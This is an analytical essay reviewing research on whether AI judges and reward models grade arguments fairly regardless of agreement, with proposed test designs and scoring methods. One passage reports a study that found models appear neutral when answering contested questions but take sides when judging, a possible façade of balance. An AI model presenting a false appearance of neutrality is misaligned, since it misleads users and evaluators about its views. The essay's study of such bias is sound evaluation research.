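*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) studies how a model's first opinion affects the reasoning it writes, using three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. It measures that opinion by the probability the model gives each answer to a multiple-choice question before it reasons.

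Their most detailed analysis was of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. The model usually kept answers it was confident about, whether or not they were right. It also wrote shorter explanations for these answers and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Edwards and Smith found similar behaviour in students, who spent less time on arguments for their own side. The model's reasoning is unlikely to correct a mistake when it mostly supports the initial answer.

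Wan and colleagues then gave one model an explanation written by another. They chose explanations that supported a different answer from the receiving model's own and contained enough information to settle the question. On common-sense questions, when Mistral-7B's own belief was weak, it adopted the answer supported by OLMo2-7B's explanation 83% of the time, but when its belief was strong, it did so only 51% of the time.

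Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model a counterargument, but it doesn't show that Mistral-7B was unfair. The model had to choose the right answer, not grade the explanation, and a judge with good reasons for a belief should be harder to persuade. The resistance is a problem only if the model is more confident than its accuracy justifies, or if it would also rate the explanation as poor. Much stronger models have since appeared, and none of the three was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

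Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested newer models of that type, comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each with and without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking version of Qwen3 with the ordinary one. Each model answered 30 questions about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Every question had two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, and Kraishan measured how much the answer changed between them.

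On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning models' answers moved an average of 0.03 more than their counterparts' answers, a difference small enough to be chance. More thinking did not reliably reduce the movement either. These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning corrects bias in general, but they have little bearing on fairness to counterarguments. Most of the questions were about other biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. On the five questions about confirmation bias, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan's main measure ignores direction, so it counts this as bias too. That is reasonable, since a judge that is too hard on its own side is unfair, but such a judge would need a different remedy from one that is too easy on its own side. With only five questions, the reversal may be chance.

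The models in this experiment also reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 used under 120 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, however many Kraishan allowed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used about 1,300 to 1,600. We can't infer from these results what happens when a model spends many thousands of tokens examining an argument.

The subject of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. Wan and colleagues found that writing out the steps raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on algebra problems from 24% to 53%, because each step gave the model something definite to work out. It lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 71% to 69%. Akinfaderin and Diallo found a case where reasoning seemed to do harm on syllogisms. Llama 4 Maverick's content effect was 10.1 when they showed it examples with the reasoning written out, and 3.8 when they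 showed it examples without the reasoning. They tested only 200 syllogisms, however, so much of the difference may be noise.

### From syllogisms to contested arguments

Replacing "birds" and "animals" with letters removes nothing needed to judge whether a syllogism is valid, because validity depends only on form. Most everyday arguments can't be judged properly this way. With letters in place of their content, the two arguments from ignorance about ghosts and drug safety would be identical, though one is much better than the other. Grading them requires knowledge of ghosts and drug trials, and whether a model agrees with the conclusions depends on much the same knowledge. The methods that won the SemEval competition therefore have no obvious counterpart for everyday arguments.

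High accuracy also limits bias much less in grading than in classification. A judge that classifies every syllogism correctly cannot show a content effect. But a judge could rank the arguments within each side of the abortion debate perfectly by quality and still give every argument on its own side an extra point. Stanovich and colleagues' findings on intelligence suggest that many people judge this way. Models may turn out to be different, but their success on syllogisms is not evidence that they will.

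The bias may also be harder to train out of models that judge contested arguments. Li and colleagues were able to train a small model to ignore content because every syllogism has a correct label. Arguments about gun control have no undisputed labels, so developers would have to rely on human ratings, which are themselves affected by whether the raters agree with the conclusion.

Optimists can reply that some defects of everyday arguments are also structural. A model that can follow a syllogism with nonsense terms should notice when an argument about abortion contradicts itself or merely restates its conclusion, whichever side it is on. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 99.2% of the time, which suggests that it can follow structure almost regardless of content. Argument quality therefore probably has a large effect on ratings when the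 structural faults are obvious. But this result doesn't show whether the model would penalize the same fault as heavily in an argument it agrees with.

Everyday arguments are also much messier than syllogisms. When Muhamad and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash syllogisms in twelve languages with irrelevant premises mixed in, its accuracy fell from 98% to 87% and its content effect rose from 2.1 to 7.3. An unbiased model with that accuracy would be expected to show an effect of about 5.5, so most of the increase could be random error. Still, a fairly small complication was enough to bring back mistakes, which a bias could influence.

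The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of the newest ones in these studies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and should do even better on short syllogisms. But the best models of 2025 were already close to perfect on short syllogisms, so we would learn very little from further improvement about how a model grades arguments for a conclusion it rejects.

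## How to score an AI judge for fairness to counterarguments

To find out how a model grades arguments for conclusions it rejects, testers need contested arguments and a way to score the model's ratings. The easiest approach would be to give models a questionnaire made for people. Researchers have tried two, but neither has shown clearly whether models are fair to counterarguments.

### Two human questionnaires given to chatbots

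Rashid and colleagues ran the Moral Competence Test 50 times on each of two versions of ChatGPT and published the average rating of every argument in the workers' dilemma. We can use these averages to calculate how much the ratings depended on which side an argument was on, which the C-score does not measure.

| | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average C-score, both stories | 19.3 | 29.0 |
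| Average rating, arguments against the workers | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Average rating, arguments for the workers | -0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gap between the sides | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Variation between the 12 averages that follows type | 54% | 31% |
| Variation that follows side | 19% | 63% |
| Remaining variation | 27% | 6% |

The version with the higher C-score had the wider gap between the sides. This is possible because the C-score also covers the doctor's dilemma and rewards consistency between the two stories. (The percentages come from averages over 50 runs, which remove most of the random variation, so they aren't comparable with a C-score from a single run.)

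But we can't conclude that ChatGPT 4.0 was less fair than the human participants. Human participants state their opinion before they rate the arguments, whereas Rashid and colleagues inferred ChatGPT's opinion from its ratings. A rater with no opinion would produce the same gap if the arguments against the workers were better.

Other researchers have used the Defining Issues Test, James Rest's rival to Lind's questionnaire. After reading a dilemma, the respondent rates the importance of 12 considerations and ranks the top four. The main result is the P-score. The respondent earns four points if the first choice belongs to Kohlberg's two highest stages, and three, two and one points if the second, third and fourth choices do. The total is then multiplied by ten, so a model whose first and third choices qualify would score 60. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Probing the Moral Development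 of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) that GPT-3 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 scored like a typical graduate student. Han and Chua ran a later version of the test ten times on each of four chatbots in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (2026). Average P-scores ranged from 57.6 for Claude 4.1 to 63.8 for ChatGPT 5.

The P-score test measures which considerations a judge thinks matter in a decision, not whether the judge can recognize a good argument for the opposite decision. A judge could put principled considerations first in every dilemma and still reject every argument against its own view. A high P-score is therefore not evidence of fairness to counterarguments.

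### Choosing topics and writing arguments

A better test can combine methods that researchers have already used separately. The combination is a proposal, as are several of the steps.

Contested topics matter most, because they have no answer key that could justify a judge's preference for one side. One published way to find such topics is to look for disagreement among experts. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one appeal judge had dissented. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) built its benchmark from 107 public controversies on the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with arguments for both sides.

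The test should also include factual topics, because many of the answers that AI judges grade are simply right or wrong. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots' opinions, included six questions of settled science, such as whether vaccines are safe and whether the earth is flat. Testers should report results for factual topics separately, since a judge has good reason to suspect the premises of an argument for a flat earth.

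Each topic needs a strong and a weak argument for each side, as in the experiments by Deans-Browne and colleagues. Ideally, the weak argument differs from the strong one only in its reasoning. A writer could replace the evidence in a strong argument with an appeal to authority of the same length and tone, then make the same change to the strong argument for the other side. Such close matching is a proposal, but *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) provides a reason to control for length. It found that how well models ranked the arguments in a debate depended on the arguments' length, at least when the models had only basic instructions.

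*Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) used a simpler defect, a reason that is acceptable in itself but irrelevant. One of its arguments blamed television for real violence on the grounds that children often talk about violent programmes while watching them. People on both sides of that question should be able to see that this argument is bad. A few arguments like this would show whether the judge takes the reasons into account at all. The Defining Issues Test includes meaningless statements for much the same purpose. But a test made up entirely of such arguments would be too easy for a capable model.

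Someone other than the writer has to confirm that the strong arguments are better, and the checkers may share the judge's bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of whether models treat countries in a conflict differently, had this problem because it used Claude as the scorer. The researchers rescored every pair of responses with GLM-4.7, a model from another family, and two people assessed 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores. Both models' scores supported the same main conclusions. But a second model helps little if it tends to give the same opinions as the first. The five models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on all 107 issues gave nearly the same mix of answers on 26 of them.

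As a possible remedy, the tester could recruit people from both sides and ask them only to compare strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion. Agreeing with the conclusion then gives neither argument an advantage. The tester keeps a pair only if both sides prefer the strong argument. This doesn't show that the strong arguments for opposite conclusions are equally strong, which is harder to check.

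### Finding out what the judge believes

To find out which side each model favoured, Triedman and Shmatikov asked it about each issue in six neutral wordings, 15 times each, without showing any arguments. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers favoured one side. In the others, the answers were less consistent or evenly split.

Testers need to ask for a model's verdict repeatedly because a single answer can be close to a coin toss. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found that on one of its several scenarios, about financial technology, six of nine leading models gave opposite verdicts to the same prompt roughly half the time. If a tester took one answer from such a model as its position, the labels "agrees" and "disagrees" would be nearly random. The measured agreement effect would then tend towards zero, and this error would make the judge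 look fair even if it favoured arguments it agreed with.

Neutral wording may not be enough either. All five models in the full MillStone test favoured the "pro" position on most issues, from 58% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. This may reflect their opinions or a tendency to say yes. Testers could find out by phrasing each question both ways, asking in some sessions whether a practice should be legal and in others whether it should be banned.

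The judge should state its position and rate the arguments in separate sessions, because a language model's answers depend on everything earlier in the conversation. A judge that has just declared its support for gun control may rate arguments to match. Asking for its position after the ratings is no better, because the arguments can change that position. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding a single argument in favour reduced this to 6.7% of the time.

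Some models won't state a position. Claude Opus 4 refused in 83.3% of trials on gun control and 37.8% on abortion, but it stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. A judge that refuses to give an opinion may still grade arguments on the same subject, so testers shouldn't record its refusal as neutrality.

Nogueira and colleagues developed a method that can get past refusals. A simulated user talks to a chatbot for five turns, either asking for its opinion with growing insistence or arguing for a side without asking. Another model then reads the conversation and decides which position the chatbot took. The researchers repeat this with users who agree with the claim, disagree with it or are undecided. Across 13 chatbots, the median rate of following the user's opinion was 50% under direct questioning and 79% in arguments. An opinion that changes with the user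 is hardly a prior belief, so a tester should count a position as the judge's own only if it is the same with all three users. The arguments in these conversations should also differ from the ones the judge will later rate.

Topics on which the judge has no stable position can still serve as a control. They should show no agreement effect, so a consistent preference for one side would suggest that the arguments are unequal in quality or that the judge has a position the tester missed.

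Scoring is also difficult because a model's stated opinion on an issue may not affect what it does. *Think Again!* (2025) gives the example of a model that states a pro-life position but doesn't apply it when advising users. If such a model showed no agreement effect as a judge, the reason might be that it never had much of an opinion, rather than that it could set its opinion aside.

### Splitting the ratings into quality and agreement

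The judge should rate each argument several times, each time in a new session so that one argument can't influence the rating of the next. If separate sessions are too expensive, testers can put several arguments in one prompt and vary their order. Tanmay and colleagues used 48 orderings per dilemma for this reason. Testers should ask the judge how well the reasons would support the conclusion if they were true, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the judge believes the conclusion. They should also record whether the judge reasons before it answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a thinking mode made judges more robust to every bias tested, so results from one mode may not apply to the other.

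Suppose a judge agrees with two arguments and gives the strong one 8 and the weak one 6. It disagrees with two others and gives the strong one 4 and the weak one 2. The average score is 5. The differences from the average are 3, 1, -1 and -3, so the total variation, measured as a sum of squares, is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20.

Strong arguments average 6 and weak ones 4, each one point from the overall average, so quality accounts for 4 × 1² = 4, or 20% of the variation. Arguments the judge agrees with average 7 and the others average 3, each two points from the overall average, so agreement accounts for 4 × 2² = 16, or the remaining 80%. The quality share is calculated like a C-score, but with two levels of quality instead of Lind's six types. The C-score leaves out the agreement share.

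These percentages can be misleading on their own. The four judges in this table have identical shares.

| Judge | Agrees: strong, weak | Disagrees: strong, weak | Quality gap | Agreement gap | Quality and agreement shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6 | 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 20%, 80% |
| B | 5.3, 5.1 | 4.9, 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20%, 80% |
| C | 4, 2 | 8, 6 | 2 | -4 | 20%, 80% |
| D | 6, 8 | 2, 4 | -2 | 4 | 20%, 80% |

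Judge A is the one in the example. Judge B gives all the arguments nearly the same score, so its bias would rarely matter in practice. Judge C underrates arguments for conclusions it agrees with, and judge D prefers weak arguments to strong ones. The shares don't show these differences, because squaring removes an effect's direction and dividing by the total removes its size. The gaps in points show both, but they depend on the rating scale and don't show how much of the variation in a judge's scores comes from quality and agreement. For example, the scores of a judge with the same gaps as judge A might also vary by several points from one run to the next. Testers should therefore report the shares, the direction of each effect and the gaps in points.

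Real results also contain some remaining variation, part of which is informative. If a judge gives ratings of 8 and 7 on its own side and 4 and 1 on the other, the same kind of defect lowers the rating by one point for an argument it agrees with and by three for an argument it rejects. The quality gap still averages 2, and the remaining variation is only 1 out of a total of 30, but this judge scrutinises counterarguments more harshly. Edwards and Smith's model predicts such a difference, though Deans-Browne and colleagues did not detect one in people in later experiments.

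One topic is far too few because, with only four ratings, quality and agreement would each appear to explain a third of the variation, on average, by chance alone. With 40 topics, chance would contribute less than 1% to each. Some topics will get higher ratings than others on both sides, so the tester should subtract each topic's average before calculating the shares of variation.

One side may still have better arguments. Comparing two judges with opposite opinions can help separate that difference in quality from the judges' preferences. In the MillStone results, Claude Opus 4 was the only model strongly against school uniforms. Suppose it rated arguments against uniforms 2 points higher than arguments for them, while a judge that supports uniforms rated the arguments for them 1 point higher. If both judges favour their own side equally, that preference accounts for 1.5 points, the average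 of the two gaps. The remaining half point of Claude's gap comes from the arguments against uniforms being better.

### A lower bar or poorer discrimination

Many AI judges only accept or reject an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint lights and sounds, is well suited to such verdicts. It assumes that the judge internally rates each argument's strength and accepts those above a threshold. An unfair judge may have a lower threshold for conclusions it agrees with, or it may be worse at telling good arguments for those conclusions from bad ones.

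Wolfe and Kurby applied the theory to everyday arguments. They calculated two numbers from *H*, the share of good arguments a person accepts, and *F*, the share of bad arguments the person accepts:

sensitivity: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is higher when the judge is better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The criterion is how strong an argument must seem for the judge to accept it, and a negative value means the judge accepts arguments easily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study whether language models act when they should.

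The next table compares two invented judges. Each judge sees equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, and accepts 60% of the arguments whose conclusion it agrees with and 40% of the others.

| | Strong accepted | Weak accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge, when it disagrees | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| First judge, when it agrees | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | -0.29 |
| Second judge, when it agrees | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | -0.26 |

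The first judge tells strong arguments from weak ones equally well on both sides but has a lower bar for its own side. A developer could correct this by raising the bar for arguments the judge agrees with. The second judge also has a lower bar for its own side, but it is only about half as sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments there, and changing the bar would not fix that.

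In Wolfe and Kurby's three experiments on arguments about spanking and television violence, students resembled the first judge. Their beliefs shifted their threshold for calling an argument sound but did not affect how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones.

The result can depend on the method of analysis, though. Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, analysed the same ratings in two ways. When they treated the six-point ratings as continuous, they found no evidence that belief affected people's ability to tell good arguments from bad. When they reduced the ratings to accept or reject and applied signal detection theory, people with stronger beliefs appeared to be better at telling them apart.

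Graded ratings avoid some of this trouble. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each point on a rating scale can serve as a separate bar, so ratings give more information than a single yes or no. The formula for d′ assumes that strong and weak arguments vary equally in how strong they seem. If they don't, moving the bar can change d′ even when the judge is no better or worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A safer measure is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that the judge rates a random strong argument above a random weak one, counting ties as half. The tester can calculate it separately for arguments whose conclusions the judge agrees with and arguments whose conclusions it rejects.

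### Pairwise judges, reward models and debate judges

Judge A, with ratings of 8, 6, 4 and 2, would do perfectly on that measure on both sides. It would still choose a weak argument it agrees with over a strong one it rejects, by 6 to 4. For a pairwise judge, which only picks the better of two answers, this suggests three kinds of comparison:

- A strong and a weak argument for the same conclusion, which measures the quality effect.
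- Two equally strong arguments for opposite conclusions, which measures the agreement effect.
- A strong argument the judge rejects against a weak one it agrees with, which shows the effect that wins when they conflict.

The judge should see each pair in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, the tester should count that as a position effect, not as a preference for either argument.

Suttle and Lillis have published the closest existing design. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments about the 15 court cases. In each trial, a judge read one argument for each party, by different advocates and in random order, and decided the case. Because every advocate argued for both parties across the trials, an advocate that kept winning must have been more persuasive. Their measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is

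p = |wins of one advocate − wins of the other| / (2 × number of trials)

Persuadability ranges from 0, when each advocate wins half the time, to 0.5, when one always wins. Across 20 judge set-ups, persuadability between the strongest and weakest advocates ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

This is a type of quality effect, assuming the more persuasive advocate makes better arguments. But Suttle and Lillis point out that a low figure is ambiguous, because the judge may be relying on its own analysis of the law or may be unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. The lowest figure came from GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, one of the weakest set-ups, so it probably wasn't the result of independent legal analysis.

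To measure fairness to counterarguments, a tester could also ask each judge to decide the case without any arguments, to find out which party it already favours. Suppose the stronger advocate wins 90% of the time when it argues for that party and 60% of the time when it argues for the other. Its overall win rate of 75% gives a persuadability of 0.25, which does not show the 30-point difference.

A judge of AI debates needs a similar baseline, but as a probability. Suppose a judge starts out 80% confident in an answer, or odds of 4 to 1. After a debate in which the better debater argues for that answer, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If an equally good case against the answer carried the same weight, it would divide the starting odds by four, from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 1. If weight is measured as the change in the logarithm of the odds, a judge that drops only to 2 to 1 gives the counterargument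 half the weight. This measure is a proposal too, and it works only if the judge's probabilities are meaningful.

Reward models have no opinion to report when asked, because they only assign a score to a piece of text. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a way around this, using survey questions with fixed answers. The reward model scores every possible answer, and a formula turns the scores *r* into shares:

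share of an answer = exp(*r* of that answer) / sum of exp(*r*) over all the answers

If "abortion should be legal" scores 2 and "abortion should be illegal" scores 1, the shares are 73% and 27%. Elle applied this calculation to seven open reward models and compared the results with the opinions of different groups of people.

The percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because doubling both scores would change them to 88% and 12% without changing how the model ranks the answers. Elle notes that training depends on how a reward model ranks answers, not on the absolute scores. A tester could therefore use this method only to find which side the model prefers, then check that the preference stays the same after rewording the answers, since a more confident sentence might score higher regardless of the opinion it expresses.

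The four arguments then need the same prompt, such as a request for a short argument about whether abortion should be legal. If the prompt asked for an argument in favour, the reward model would rightly give an argument against a lower score. Since reward models use different scales, the tester should also divide each model's quality and agreement gaps by the standard deviation of its scores. These proposed steps go beyond what Elle did.

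### Memorised tests and uniform answers

A model may have seen a published test during training. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether ChatGPT had seen Lind's two stories. Tanmay and colleagues wrote four new dilemmas to avoid this problem, and on one of them GPT-4 did worse than most of the other models.

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes stronger evidence from two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues. In the first, which used published moral vignettes, GPT-4o outscored non-expert people on four of five dimensions of moral competence. MINT Lab argues that such results don't survive closer scrutiny, citing the second experiment, which used new scenarios with the morally relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. These scenarios were harder as well as unfamiliar, so we can't tell how much of the original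 advantage came from memory. A cleaner test of an AI judge would compare its scores on published arguments with its scores on new ones of the same kind that the tester keeps private.

A judge may also treat both sides alike without following the arguments. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Most of the papers compared the models' answers with a supposedly correct one, and *Beyond Verdicts* recommends assessing consistency and reasonableness instead. Lind's test measures consistency, which is not always a sign of good judgment.

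In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six moral dilemmas from 13 models and had other models sort them into Kohlberg's stages. The sorting models placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people, and each model reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. Some models also gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. That is plausible, but with so many answers in two stages, there is little room for variation between dilemmas. The sorting models may also have been responding to lofty vocabulary.

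If Kasat and colleagues are right, a judge could get a high C-score by rewarding any argument, on either side, that mentions rights or human dignity. The proposed test has the same weakness if its strong arguments sound more principled than its weak ones. Test writers can prevent this by wording half of the strong arguments and half of the weak ones in the language of rights and dignity, and the rest in plain language. A judge that rates weak arguments in principled language above strong ones in plain language is mostly grading vocabulary, even if its agreement effect is zero.

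## Whether AI graders and reward models score the reasoning or the answer

When an AI judge marks a wrong answer correct, it may have missed a flaw in the reasoning, or it may have favored that answer before reading the reasoning. Researchers can begin to distinguish these causes by having the judge answer the question on its own.

### Judges that grade against their own answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI judges grade answers to questions that the judges themselves get wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, such as how a company should account for a two-year telephone lease. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test for chatbots. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer, failing it if it contained any mistake. The researchers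 left out the 14% of cases where the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, reasoned about them and picked the one it thought was correct. As a reference, it had its own earlier answer, a human expert's answer or nothing. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

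| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: expert's answer | Could not: no reference | Could not: own answer | Could not: expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | -0.08 | -0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
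| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If we ignore ties, a kappa of 0.78 means that GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer. On questions it couldn't answer, it picked correctly about 65% of the time. Those questions were presumably harder, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o reached about 92% on them when it was given the expert's answer.

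Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that judges favor answers they agree with, but it doesn't show that they were unfair. They had to say which answer was correct, and a judge's own view is relevant to that. They also didn't simply pick whichever answer matched their own. If they had, then on questions they had got wrong, they would have chosen the incorrect answer every time it contained their own mistake, and their kappas on those questions would probably have been well below zero. Only Phi-4's was negative, and only slightly. The judges seem to have partly guessed and partly followed the reasoning.

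Four of the five judges did slightly worse when given their own wrong answer as a reference, although the drops were within or close to the margins of error. The drop was larger when the researchers edited the experts' answers to reach a wrong result and used those as references, on questions that GPT-4o could answer. The judges' kappa was 0.69 with the expert's original answer, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited answer. The low score with edited answers came mostly from judges rejecting correct answers.

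This is close to an experiment missing from the research on political arguments, in which researchers would change a rater's belief and see whether the ratings change with it. But the judges may only have been following the reference, since graders normally treat a reference as correct. In a few cases, a judge identified the reference as wrong and rejected it.

### What a reference answer can and can't fix

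Every judge in the study graded better when given an expert's reference answer. With one, even a small model like Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o did without one. References that GPT-4o wrote and people then verified worked nearly as well as human ones, with a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69. Someone does have to check them, because Krumdick and colleagues found wrong results or invalid reasoning in 15 of the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions.

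A reference answer can be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers the references leave out. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

Another possible remedy is to have experts label a small sample of answers and use those labels to statistically correct a large number of AI verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without an AI judge would still need at least 500 with one. The limit applies where developers would most like to save labels, in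 evaluating new models that may be better than every available judge.

Giving a judge a reference answer also doesn't make it assess the reasoning. The reference replaces the judge's own answer with a better one, so a judge that grades only conclusions will grade them more accurately. That is enough for accounting questions, but it doesn't help with arguments about gun control, which have no reference answer.

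### Broken reasoning with a correct answer

The fallacy-oversight test in CALM, a benchmark of biases in AI judges, measures how judges respond when an answer's reasoning is ruined but its conclusion stays correct. It uses 500 questions in maths and science. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers with the correct result, one clearer than the other. It then rewrote the clearer answer with nonsensical reasoning and the same result. One rewritten answer correctly concludes that a pen costs $1, but its reasoning involves unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that preferred the clearer answer before the rewrite should now prefer the other one.

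Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the test in October 2026 on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Their score is

overlooked flaws = share of verdicts that stay the same − share that change when the original prompt is repeated

The subtraction accounts for random changes in the judges' verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35 flaws per 100, GPT-4o overlooked 1, and the 2026 judges overlooked between 2 and 10. That would make the newer judges slightly worse than GPT-4o at detecting flaws.

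But the score measures whether the verdict changed, not whether it was right. If a judge initially preferred the less clear answer and still prefers it after the other has been turned into nonsense, its verdict is now correct, but the test counts it as an overlooked flaw. This table roughly corrects for this by subtracting the verdicts that initially favoured the less clear answer.

| Judge | Published score | Verdicts unchanged (%) | Favoured the less clear answer at first (%) | Difference |
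|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 38 | 14 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last column estimates how often a judge kept preferring an answer after its reasoning became absurd. It is approximate because the figures for first preferences are averages over several tests with overlapping questions. The improvement since GPT-3.5 Turbo is real, but most of the apparent decline since GPT-4o disappears in this column, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash still looks noticeably worse.

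So current judges consider the reasoning as well as the result, at least when the reasoning is this bad. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. These missed between 1 and 12 of every 100 flaws, so a judge doesn't need to write out its reasoning to notice obvious flaws, such as a dragon appearing in an arithmetic problem.

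Both answers reach the same correct conclusion, which the judge presumably accepts, so the test measures the effect of argument quality but not of agreement. A crossed design would also include broken reasoning for conclusions the judge rejects.

Real mistakes are also less conspicuous. GPT-4-Turbo was told to make the reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible", whereas a model that gets something wrong usually gives a sensible-looking explanation. Research published in October 2026 found that plausible explanations can mislead AI judges. This is nearly the opposite of grading the conclusion, since an explanation would not mislead a judge that scored only whether it agreed with the conclusion.

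Judges also respond to tone, apart from the reasoning or the result. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. One angry version opened with a complaint about having to spell out the price of two cars. Part of this reaction is reasonable, because the judges' instructions mentioned helpfulness as well as accuracy, and some of the rewrites may have made the answers harder to follow. But the effect was far larger than any the same judges showed when told that most people preferred the other answer.

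### Taking sides on contested questions

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They gave these to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When answering, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, they read two short arguments for opposite sides, written by another copy of the same model, and could pick a winner or declare a tie. In a third version, they scored each argument separately from 0 to 10.

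All five models were less neutral when they compared arguments than when they answered the questions themselves. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that a model's balanced answers may be a façade. They also report that, as judges, the models consistently leaned towards "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, and towards watching sport on television over going to the match, because television is more convenient.

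This may be an agreement effect, but picking a winner doesn't prove it, because someone can think a question is debatable and still find one argument about it better. The arguments may also have differed in quality. Another copy of the model checked that each argument stuck to its assigned side, but that doesn't ensure the two were equally good. A model may well write better arguments for the side it leans towards, and a judge that prefers those arguments would be rating them fairly.

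The scoring format also affects how much bias shows. Suppose a judge would rate equally good arguments 5.2 on the side it favours and 4.8 on the other. If it scores them separately in whole numbers, both get a 5 and it looks neutral. If it compares them, it may pick the side it favours every time. Pairwise comparison can therefore turn a slight preference into one-sided verdicts, which matters because developers often train models on pairwise verdicts.

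In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o usually picked a side even when it was only answering the question, so part of the difference between roles may come from how strongly each prompt encourages a neutral response.

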